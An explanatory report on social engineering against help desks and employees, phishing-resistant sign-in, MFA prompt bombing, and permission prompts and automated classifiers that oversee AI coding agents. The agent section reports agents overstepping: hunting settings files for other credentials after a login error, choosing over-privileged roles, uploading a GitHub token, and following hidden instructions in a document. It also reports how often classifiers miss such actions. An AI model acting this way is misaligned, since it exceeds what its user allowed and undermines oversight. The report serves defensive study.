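The requirements depend on how strong the login is. NIST's level 1 allows a single proof, level 2 requires two, and level 3 requires a cryptographic key that can't be copied out of its hardware.

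| Account | What the user needs for recovery |
|---|---|
| Level 1, with no identity check on record | One recovery code |
| Level 2 | Two codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a remaining proof such as a password, or a repeat identity check |
| Level 3, after an ordinary identity check | The same as level 2 |
| Level 3, after the strictest identity check, done in person | A match with the face, fingerprint or other biometric recorded at that check |

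Requiring two different methods makes it less likely that one theft will defeat both. An attacker would normally need two thefts to get both a code on paper in Dana's desk and a code sent to her email.

The recovery rules for level 3 are lenient, however. Someone who normally signs in with a hardware key, the strongest kind of login, may be able to recover the account with a password and a code sent by text message. NIST allows this even though it restricts codes sent over the telephone network for ordinary logins, where an organisation may use them only if it accepts the risk and offers an alternative. An organisation that has bought hardware keys should consider stricter recovery rules than NIST's.

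Codes sent by text or voice expire after 10 minutes, and codes sent by email after 24 hours. A code sent by post lasts 21 days within the contiguous United States and 30 days elsewhere. If the code goes to a trusted associate, the service may allow another 24 hours for the associate to pass it on. Short lifetimes matter because an issued code may have as few as six digits, though NIST also requires services to limit the number of guesses. These limits don't protect a user who reads the code to a caller posing as the IT department.

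Services must also notify the user of every recovery. They must support at least two notification addresses per account and send the notice to all non-postal addresses. For a level 3 account, they must send a letter as well. Each notice must explain what to do if the user did not request the recovery.

A notice helps only if the real user sees it in time. At the Co-op, about an hour passed between the reset and the first misuse, which might have been long enough for the employee to object. Other companies can't count on an hour. McWalters reports that the median time between a successful intrusion and its hand-off to another attacker fell from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. A hand-off does no damage itself, but attackers who move this fast leave little time for a letter to arrive. A company could gain time by limiting what a newly recovered account can do for the first day, though this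 would inconvenience honest users.

NIST also makes it easier to disable a lost device than to replace it. A user needs only one proof to report the loss, and the service must then promptly disable the device. NIST reasons that leaving a stolen device active usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake. When Dana calls about her phone, a help desk can likewise block it at once, then take as long as it needs to decide whether the caller should get a new one.

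### When another company runs the desk

Many organisations pay a contractor to answer these calls. The FBI and CISA say Scattered Spider has abused the trust between companies and their contracted help desks, and has broken into outside services that have access to several potential targets. A contractor's staff are also less likely to know the client's employees, so they depend more on formal checks.

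Outsourcing a help desk also means that one company sets the identity checks and another company's staff perform them. According to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Clorox says it gave Cognizant "straight-forward procedures" for verifying callers. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025) adds that the desk had to use Clorox's own identity system, MyID, and notify the relevant people after each reset.

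If Clorox is right, Cognizant's workers could reset an account without completing the required check. The reset software could have prevented that by blocking any change until the check succeeded. Such a block would protect an in-house desk too, but it is especially useful with a contractor, because the client can enforce its rule without supervising every call. It would also take some pressure off workers, because they could not make an exception even for an angry executive.

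Cognizant's reply raises the separate question of whether a help-desk contractor should bear the cost when the client's other defences fail to contain an intruder. The two companies could both be right, because a desk can wrongly grant access to a network that its owner has protected badly. The Co-op's experience shows how much an organisation can still do to defend itself after a fraudulent reset, and that defence is usually the client's job.

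The contract may determine who pays. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, Cognizant gives a general warning, not specific to Clorox, that its contractual limits on liability for negligence may not always hold. Such limits often don't cover gross negligence, so Clorox's claim of gross negligence may be especially important to the lawsuit. Even a successful claim can take years. Clorox was still in court more than two and a half years after the attack, so a right to compensation is a poor substitute for a working identity check.

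In *What to learn from the M&S and Co-op cyber attacks*, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) advises companies to find out whether their provider subcontracts any of the work and what access those subcontractors have. McWalters recommends dropping speed targets for calls that involve identity checks, and a client that has outsourced its help desk would need to write that into the contract. If the provider still earns more by closing calls quickly, its workers will have a reason to skip a call-back that takes several minutes. The client can also have its own staff reset administrator accounts, since they handle fewer requests and are more likely to know the people making them.

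## Callers who pose as the IT department

An attacker can phone an employee and claim to be from IT. The caller gives the employee a reason to log in and directs them to a copy of the company's login page. That page passes whatever the employee types to the real site, and the attacker keeps the resulting session. The help desk's checks on callers don't apply, however thorough they are, because nobody contacts the help desk.

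### The call to Odido

In February 2026 criminals stole the personal data of about 6.2 million people from Odido, a Dutch telecoms company. Police released part of a recorded call that September. According to the police account in rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Nederland* (2026), a Dutch-speaking man phoned customer service and posed as an IT colleague with a problem to fix. He used so much internal terminology that the employee believed him. The employee entered a username and password, and then a verification code, on a copy of Odido's login page. The caller then said the problem was solved.

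Odido's second proof therefore cost the attacker only one more step in a friendly conversation.

A police spokesman said in rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Driebergen* (2026) that a voice expert had concluded the caller's voice was not AI-generated. Whittaker's *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Troy Hunt, who described the method as "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page". The expert examined only the voice, so AI could still have helped with the false page or the research, but the police account describes nothing that would have required it. Whittaker, a journalist who has interviewed hacking groups, writes that the top voice phishers don't use AI.

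Total Telecom's *Hackers pose as IT department to break into Odido's systems* gave a different account early on, citing anonymous sources who said staff had fallen for phishing emails and then approved a login by phone. The police account is more reliable because investigators have the recording.

Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026) reports that Odido became suspicious after a first call and alerted its staff, but that a second call succeeded the next day, 6 February. That would be discouraging evidence about how well warnings work, though nobody has said whether the employee who took the second call had seen the alert. However, Odido's chief executive, Tisha van Lammeren, says the attackers downloaded the data on 5 February, according to Techzine's *Hackers tipped off Dutch telco Odido about its own data breach*. If she is right,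 either the second call took place earlier than reported or the attackers already had access.

Van Lammeren also said that Odido blocked the account within an hour, but that an internal investigation wrongly concluded nothing was missing. The company learned of the theft two days later from ShinyHunters, the group that claimed the attack. If the whole download took place within that hour, the attackers copied the records of more than 1,700 customers a second on average. No customer-service worker needs records at that rate, so a limit on how many records one account can open would probably have protected most of the data, even after the false login.

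Darroch's *Police believe Dutch gang was behind Odido mass data hack* (2026) reports that the group demanded €1 million. The group published the data when Odido refused to pay. In September police arrested a 24-year-old Amsterdam man on suspicion of involvement with ShinyHunters. Gore-Langton's *Amsterdam man arrested over links to ShinyHunters hacking group* (2026) does not identify him as the caller.

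### UNC6671 and the financial firms

An extortion group that Google calls UNC6671 relies on the same kind of call. SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions* says the group emerged in early 2026 as BlackFile and had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain by May. BlackFile then announced its retirement, but Google reported on 6 August that the calls had continued under the names Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon.

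The attackers targeted a wide range of businesses in April and May, technology and hospitality companies in June, and financial, private equity and law firms by July, according to *UNC6671 Runs Multi-Brand Vishing Extortion Against Financial and Legal Cloud Environments*, a summary of Google's findings by the security vendor Ampcus Cyber. They registered a new phishing domain about every 1.6 days. *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, reports that the callers targeted dozens of prominent US financial institutions and rang employees' personal phones. A company can't screen or record those calls as it could calls on its own lines.

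The security firm Arctic Wolf tracks activity that closely resembles UNC6671's and finds that the callers most often target directors, vice-presidents and other executives. Markovic's *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (2026) gives Arctic Wolf's list of affected industries, which starts with construction and healthcare and has finance further down. Arctic Wolf based the list on the fake pages it found, so the difference from Google's account may reflect what each firm can see as much as whom the attackers prefer.

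Google traced 141.65 bitcoin, about $10.69 million, in payments made to 18 BlackFile wallets between January and May 2026. If Google has attributed the wallets correctly, this sum is best read as a minimum for BlackFile's income. The average of roughly $594,000 per wallet isn't the size of a typical ransom, since one victim can pay into several wallets and several victims can share one. The payments came before the summer focus on finance, so they don't show what the financial firms paid. Security Affairs' *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* says that some companies did pay, without naming them. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of calls.

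The evidence that particular firms suffered a breach is much weaker. SiliconANGLE's *Blackstone, KKR and CME targeted in vishing wave tied to BlackFile crew* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that the phishing domains contained the names of intended victims, including the investment firms Blackstone, KKR and Apollo. Such a domain shows that someone prepared to impersonate the company, but not that an employee logged in. None of the firms named had confirmed a breach, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig denied one.

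UNC6671 may not be a single group. Google attributes the four names to the same actor "or closely connected operators", as Mitchell's *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift* (2026) puts it. Arctic Wolf likewise says the names may belong to affiliates or reflect rebranding.

### Why a false page can relay a code but not a signature

*Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes UNC6671's technique for getting past multi-factor sign-in as "adversary-in-the-middle". A fake page sits between the employee and the real site and relays the login from one to the other.

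Typed codes offer no protection against this. An authenticator app calculates each code from a secret it shares with the genuine site and from the current time:

code = *f*(secret, time)

The code doesn't depend on the page's address, so it is the same wherever the employee types it. The genuine site receives the right digits and can't detect that they came through someone else's page. A short expiry time doesn't help much, because software can forward the code immediately. A prompt that the employee approves on a phone has a similar weakness if it isn't tied to the page where the login began.

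Phishing-resistant sign-in includes the address in the proof. When Dana registers a hardware key or passkey with the payroll site, her device creates two linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key, gives the site the public key, and stores the site's address with the pair. Each later login then works as follows:

1. The site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
2. Dana's browser adds the address of the page it has actually loaded.
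3. The device looks for a private key registered for that address. If it finds one, and Dana touches or unlocks the device, it signs the challenge and the address together.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent and that the address is its own.

So the proof depends on where Dana is:

proof = sign(private key, challenge, address)

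Suppose a caller has led Dana to a false payroll page. The attacker can fetch a real challenge from the payroll site and pass it to her browser, but the browser adds the false page's address. The device has no key for that address, so it signs nothing. Even if it did sign, the signature would cover the false address and the real site would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address afterwards, because any change makes the signature invalid. The attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because each login uses a new challenge.

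The login will fail even if Dana believes everything the caller says and doesn't notice a misspelt address, which most phishing training teaches people to spot.

Cloudflare, an American internet company, reported in 2022 that attackers had sent its staff text messages with a link to a false login page built to relay typed codes. Three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because Cloudflare required a hardware key for every application. The communications company Twilio was breached in a similar attack at about the same time. The two cases are not a controlled comparison, and the attackers texted staff instead of calling them, but the false page worked like those that callers use.

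### What phishing-resistant sign-in does not stop

The protection applies only to the moment of login, and callers can aim at what happens before or after it.

An attacker who can add a new device to an account has lasting access. TechNadu's *Mandiant Reports ShinyHunters Extortion Tactics, Vishing, and SSO Compromise Target Cloud Environments* describes intruders who obtained passwords and codes by phone and then registered their own devices for multi-factor sign-in. If a company requires hardware keys for login but lets anyone with a password and a typed code register a new key, an attacker who obtains both can register their own. The company can close this gap by requiring an existing key to add another, and by requiring full account recovery when a user has lost all their keys.

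Enrolment also gives callers a plausible reason to phone. Arctic Wolf found that they offered help with what sounded like routine passkey or multi-factor setup, and ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* reports that callers told a similar story about updated settings. A company introducing passkeys should tell staff beforehand how enrolment will happen and that nobody will phone them to start it.

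Many companies let people who have forgotten their hardware key log in with a password or typed code instead. As long as the real site accepts a code, an attacker can use a fake page to collect one and bypass the key. A hardware key therefore protects an account only once the company has turned off the weaker methods for that account, which is much more practical if each person has a second key.

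An attacker who steals a session cookie can use the account without logging in, however secure the original login was. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes attackers who use social engineering to steal these cookies. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen cookie works. Some systems can also tie a session to one device, so that a copied cookie doesn't work on another.

Remote-control software lets an attacker work from the employee's own computer, where the network address is genuine and the employee may already be logged in. *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a different extortion group, UNC3753, that used phone calls to gain remote access at dozens of American law, finance and professional-services firms between January and May 2026. A company can block remote-control programs that its IT department doesn't use.

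People who may have been connected with that group also tried to enter offices by posing as IT technicians, aiming to copy data to USB drives, according to TechNadu's *UNC3753 Targeted US Law Firms in Vishing Extortion Campaign*. No login method would stop someone from using a computer that is already unlocked.

A caller can also persuade an employee who has logged in securely to authorise an outside application to read company data, as happened in the 2025 campaign that Mandiant investigated. Google disclosed in an update to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) that similar activity had reached one of its databases of business contacts in June 2025. Companies can require an administrator to approve each new application, so that the employee on the phone can't authorise one alone.

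### How many people use it

Most employees who use multi-factor sign-in still rely on methods that a fake login page can relay. Okta, which runs login systems for thousands of companies, reported that about 70 per cent of its users used some form of multi-factor sign-in in January 2025. About 14 per cent of all users signed in with phishing-resistant methods, up from less than 9 per cent a year earlier.

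In a survey published in February 2025 by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, 87 per cent of the large American and British companies covered had introduced passkeys for staff or were doing so. This result is compatible with Okta's, which seems much less encouraging. Okta counted users, while the survey counts a company even if only its administrators have passkeys. Both figures are nearly two years old and adoption has probably grown since, but neither shows how many companies have turned off the weaker methods.

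### How staff can check a caller from IT

Knowing a company's jargon is poor evidence that a caller works there, as Odido found. The displayed phone number is also poor evidence, because callers can forge it.

The most reliable check is for the employee to hang up, find the help desk's number on the company's internal site or the back of a staff badge, and call to ask whether someone there has just called. The help desk must record its outgoing calls so that whoever answers can find out. Checking takes little time overall because genuine calls of this kind are fairly rare. If each of 5,000 employees received one a year and spent three minutes checking it, the company would lose 250 hours of work a year.

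An employee can instead open the company's support site from a saved bookmark and look for a request that matches the call. This is quicker, but a match helps verify the caller only if IT staff alone can create such requests. A confirming message in the company's chat system is weaker evidence, because the FBI and CISA have found intruders using company chat systems to deceive employees.

Companies can also make it unnecessary for employees to judge the caller. IT can promise never to ask anyone to follow a login link, read out a code or install software during a call that IT began. If a job requires a login, the employee opens the site without using a link or address from the caller. The promise is useful only if technicians always keep it, unlike the rule against telephoned orders in Hofling's study, which real doctors often broke.

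A simpler promise, that IT will never call a personal phone, would be hard to keep, because the help desk may need to call Dana at home to check whether a request to reset her account came from her.

Arctic Wolf recommends training help-desk staff to recognise these calls, but it also reports that the callers mostly ring executives. Executives and their assistants therefore need the same instructions, and technicians need to know that managers won't blame them when an executive hangs up to check. Receptionists can apply the same rule to visitors by ringing IT before letting an unexpected technician use a computer.

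Employees who realise only after logging in that the caller was an impostor should report it immediately. Changing the password may leave the intruder's session and any newly registered device working, so the security team should also end every open session, remove devices and applications that the employee doesn't recognise, and check the logs for downloads before concluding that nothing was taken.

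## Approval prompts from login systems and AI agents

Odido's attacker needed an employee to type a code into a fake page. When the second proof of identity is a prompt on a phone, the employee only has to tap once to approve the login. AI agents also show their users permission prompts before steps such as running a command or sending a file. In both cases the approver sees a line or two of text about something happening elsewhere, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

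### The contractor at Uber

In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's systems through an outside contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password from criminals after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received an approval request. The contractor didn't approve the first requests but eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in.

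The attacker then accessed several other employees' accounts and gained greater permissions in tools including Slack, the company's chat system. They also downloaded internal messages and some information about invoices. Uber found no sign that the attacker had accessed the databases holding customers' card numbers and trip histories.

CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) says an attacker with a stolen password can trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time, a technique it calls "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing". People may accept a prompt by accident, to stop the interruptions, or because they think it came from their own login.

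Fatigue may not fully explain the Uber case. Dark Reading reports that the attacker also messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as tech support, and told them to accept the prompt. Uber's statement doesn't mention this. If it is true, the contractor gave in to deception as well as repeated prompts, and a control aimed only at tired or careless approvals might not have stopped the attack.

### Number matching and limits on prompts

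With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone app to approve the login. Someone who didn't start the login can't see that screen, so they can't approve it just by tapping "yes" to silence the phone. A random two-digit guess would be right about once in a hundred attempts.

The main evidence for number matching comes from Alex Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022), Weinert reports that about 1 per cent of users accept a simple prompt the first time they get one. In studies at customer organisations, number matching "eliminated" fatigue attacks when combined with details of the login's location and application. Weinert doesn't say how many users or attacks the studies covered, and the two changes were made together, so the result can't show how much number matching did alone.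 Microsoft turned on number matching for all push prompts in its Authenticator app from 8 May 2023, according to its *How number matching works in multifactor authentication push notifications for Authenticator*.

Typing the number matters because users have to see it first. If they only have to tap to confirm that codes on two screens match, they can approve a login without comparing them. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) tested this tap-to-confirm design with 65 people in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*. Participants approved more than 95 per cent of genuine logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones.

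Even with number matching, an attacker can trick a user into approving a login. A contractor who believed the person on WhatsApp was from tech support might have typed in a number that person supplied. CISA therefore recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant sign-in.

A limit on prompts gives an attacker fewer chances. If each prompt had an independent 1 per cent chance of acceptance, at least one of 50 prompts would be accepted about 39 per cent of the time, and at least one of three about 3 per cent of the time. Real prompts aren't independent, since one refusal may make a person more alert or more irritated, and neither CISA nor Weinert reports the effect of a limit in practice. A strict limit could also let an attacker stop Dana from logging in by using up her prompts.

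Unexpected prompts are best treated as evidence that someone else has the password. CISA recommends investigating refused prompts, and Weinert describes a setting that makes a user change their password after a risky login attempt fails at the prompt. Ignored prompts are much weaker evidence, because users sometimes don't complete the prompts for their own logins. Prapty and Tsudik's *DuoLungo* (2026) found that, among 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, 4.35 per cent of authentications failed because the user hadn't completed the prompt. At that rate, a company that sends 10,000 prompts a day would have 435 incomplete ones, too many to investigate, so the app needs a separate "this wasn't me" button.

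Prompt bombing continued after Microsoft's change. According to DomainTools, Verizon's 2025 report found it in 14 per cent of social engineering incidents.

### What a user grants to an agent

An agent working on someone's computer often has that person's access to files and services. When the person approves a command, they approve everything it does with that access, including effects the prompt doesn't describe. Many products also offer to remember the approval, which makes it a standing permission.

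Standing permissions are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, almost half of the coding agent's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off altogether.

An agent with legitimate access may ask for more because its access doesn't cover the whole task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other credentials. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. An agent may also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a document it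 has read.

Sometimes the agent picks a more powerful tool than it needs. In one case inside Anthropic, an engineer wanted read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 per cent of the time. A broad permission makes the agent less likely to get stuck, so it has little reason to prefer a narrow one unless something penalises the broad choice.

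### What a 97 per cent approval rate can and can't show

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent in Anthropic's earlier article. That could mean that nearly all requests are harmless, or that people approve without reading. The rate alone can't separate the two. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, then:

approval rate = (1 − *h*) × share of harmless requests approved + *h* × share of harmful requests approved

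Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful. A careful user approves 98 per cent of harmless requests and 10 per cent of harmful ones, while a careless user approves 97 per cent of everything. Both approve about 97 per cent of requests overall, but over 1,000 requests the careful user approves one harmful request and the careless user nearly ten.

The useful figure is how often people approve requests known to be harmful, and the most direct way to measure it is to plant some. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent refused when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

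The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers guarding their own code may do better. Part of the fall over a session could also have occurred because fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts. Even so, 13.6 per cent is too low for harmless requests to fully explain the high approval rate.

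Two smaller experiments found more refusals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge requests from office agents. The table covers only the participants who saw an ordinary prompt for every action.

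| Experiment | Participants | Bad requests shown to each | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45% |

People refused bad requests least often where such requests were rarest, which is also the situation closest to real use. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity is the cause, including in what they counted as bad. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people, 30 allowed the call, and many may have read the request and liked it. Without that request, the refusal rate rises to 68 per cent.

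Logs could also provide evidence of whether people read prompts, without planted requests. People who read them should take longer over complicated prompts and refuse risky actions more often. Anthropic's data include one such contrast, since users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Users evidently read these plans, though they may reject one only because they want the work done differently.

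### Habituation and misplaced confidence

Hossain and colleagues summarise similar findings about older kinds of warning. Few phone users paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. This research also found that a warning's design strongly affects how well it works, so habituation isn't inevitable.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and people tend to overstate their diligence. Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect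 fatigue.

Paying attention doesn't guarantee a good decision. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output instead of checking it properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents' work, running tests and inspecting results throughout. They still missed silent defects because they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about as confident on the tasks where they did badly as on the others.

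Oversight can help when people are willing to stop the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that supervising an agent made participants less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. Participants often avoided the designs by ending the task when the agent behaved unexpectedly, which is safe but leaves the work undone. Some also missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the screen it was operating. In July 2026, the maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code had help that a permission prompt doesn't offer, because an outsider had tested the code.

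### Narrow credentials and brokers

Operators can depend less on the approver by having each approval grant a credential that opens only what the task needs and expires quickly. For example, Dana could give her payroll agent a token that only lets it read last month's timesheets and expires after 15 minutes. If the token leaked the next day, whoever found it couldn't use it.

Many agents instead hold a static API key, a long string of characters that a service accepts from anyone who has it. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, the service can't tell the intended agent from an intruder using the same key, and people change such keys by hand and irregularly. Short-lived credentials fix much of this, but they can't establish that an agent is using its access for what the user intended, so an agent whose credential lasts 15 minutes can still do damage before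 it expires.

Narrow credentials require more administration and cause more interruptions. Somebody has to work out which permissions each task needs, and if they grant too few, the agent stops and asks for more. If Dana approves that request without reading it, she gains little from the narrow credential. Companies already find it hard to match permissions to needs for ordinary accounts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions.

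A broker is a separate program that keeps the credential away from the agent. When the agent asks for the timesheets, the broker checks the request against its rules, adds the credential, sends the request to the payroll service and returns only the timesheets. Because the credential "is never a value the agent holds" (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026), the agent can't reveal it. Anthropic's log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A broker could have prevented this by keeping the token out of the agent's reach.

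But a broker doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it gets through the broker. If the rules let the agent change bank details, a deceived agent can ask for a harmful change and the broker will make it. The broker is also a valuable target because it holds everyone's credentials. And the company has to connect it to every service the agents use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent systems still handle secrets in improvised ways, without common standards.

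A more ambitious proposal, *Agent Authenticator* (2026), would give each agent a key locked in hardware and a limited mandate signed by a person. It would also tie every action to the agent's credential and to whoever authorised it. A help desk could use that record to see whether a request came from Dana or from her agent, but only if both the agent and the service supported the scheme.

### Prompts that the system writes

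An approver who reads the whole prompt can still approve a harmful request if the prompt omits important information. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt that the file contains the raw rows. Key holders face a similar problem when they sign a transaction whose true contents they can't see.

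In the researchers' solution, the facts in the prompt come from a separate recorder that logs what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. They compared four versions, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
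| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, which only organised the same facts better, may have had no effect. After adjustment, its estimated effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests.

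This design also took twice as long to answer as the ordinary prompt. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. People in a brief study may accept that, but busy employees may start to skim, which would shrink the advantage. The design therefore suits a few important requests better than frequent routine ones.

### Automatic screening

Automatic screening is meant to reduce the number of approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, file reads and edits within the project go ahead without review. A second AI model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions such as shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks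 three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands that it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The classifier blocked 89 per cent and let through 116. The testers had refused only 6 of those 116, so adding ordinary human review would have caught about one in twenty of the classifier's misses.

The classifier did worse on less obvious cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. When the classifier missed an action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, and the agent usually just had to retry.

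In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, with much less favourable results. The tasks were routine, such as deleting old files, but the requests often left out a limit, for instance that the agent should delete only the user's own files. The researchers then added the missing limits and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

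| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples are small, and Claude Code's checker missed between 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on different runs. But the improvement is large for all three products. The poor first results are consistent with Anthropic's 89 per cent, because Anthropic's commands were plainly dangerous, while most of Yang's out-of-scope actions broke rules the checker hadn't been given. A human approver who didn't know the rules would have had the same trouble.

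Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 repeated tasks with the limits written in, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. An explicit prohibition had a similar effect in AISI's replays of the GitHub attack. Writing a sentence about scope takes little effort, but the user has to know which limits to include, as Yang's team already did.

Yan's experiment shows that seeing fewer prompts doesn't by itself make people stricter, although screening is meant to leave them more attention for each one. People who saw 10 prompts after automatic screening approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 per cent for people who saw all 18. Participants who set their own rules in advance saw about 11 prompts and approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that reached them. They had mostly chosen "ask me", so their rules decided little.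 A session of 18 actions is too short to test fatigue over a working day.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They might do this better by approving plans, which Claude Code's users reject far more often than single actions. A plan that listed the files, accounts and services the agent could touch would also give the checker the limits that Yang's original requests lacked.

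## On-call staff and emergency access

Live systems fail at all hours, so high-stakes changes to them often happen at night. An on-call engineer carries a phone outside office hours and repairs whatever breaks. To make these repairs, the engineer usually has permission to restart services, undo recent changes, read data that is normally off limits and give other people temporary access.

During the day, a manager and a colleague who knows the requester might review a request for administrator rights. At three in the morning both are asleep, and waiting for them prolongs an outage that costs money every minute. A serious failure also brings in people the on-call engineer has never met, such as a supplier's technician or a manager from another office, so an unfamiliar name is no longer a warning sign.

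### Forged requests in the name of the police

The best-documented abuse of an urgent channel involves police requests to technology companies for user data. US law generally forbids online services from disclosing users' records without legal process. It makes an exception if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. Police invoke this exception with an emergency data request, which no judge has to approve first. Whoever is on duty at the company has to decide whether the emergency is real and whether the requester is a police officer.

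The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, examined the extortion group Lapsus$ in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). Lapsus$ was loosely organised, and some of its members were teenagers. They forged emergency requests to get personal information about their targets. The employees who answered these requests gave away only data, but the attackers used some of it to take over victims' phone numbers and receive their sign-in codes.

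The board found that the process varied by company and often had no way to authenticate the sender. Researchers were tracking at least 112 domains, some belonging to police forces, that attackers had used for forged requests. A genuine police address therefore shows only that the sender has access to a police mailbox. Krebs on Security (2024) reports a recent increase in criminal services that send such requests from hacked police accounts.

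According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft and Computer Hacking Crimes*, Sagar Steven Singh and Nicholas Ceraolo, members of a group called ViLE, were sentenced in 2025 to 27 and 25 months in prison respectively, and investigators said the men had faked life-threatening situations to get around normal procedure. QNS (2025) reports that Ceraolo used a Bangladeshi police account to persuade a social media platform to hand over a subscriber's home address, email address and phone number.

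Some forged police requests succeed even when they don't come from a police email account. 404 Media reported that Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who had posed as a police officer using a ProtonMail address. He then drove, armed with a knife, to where he believed she lived.

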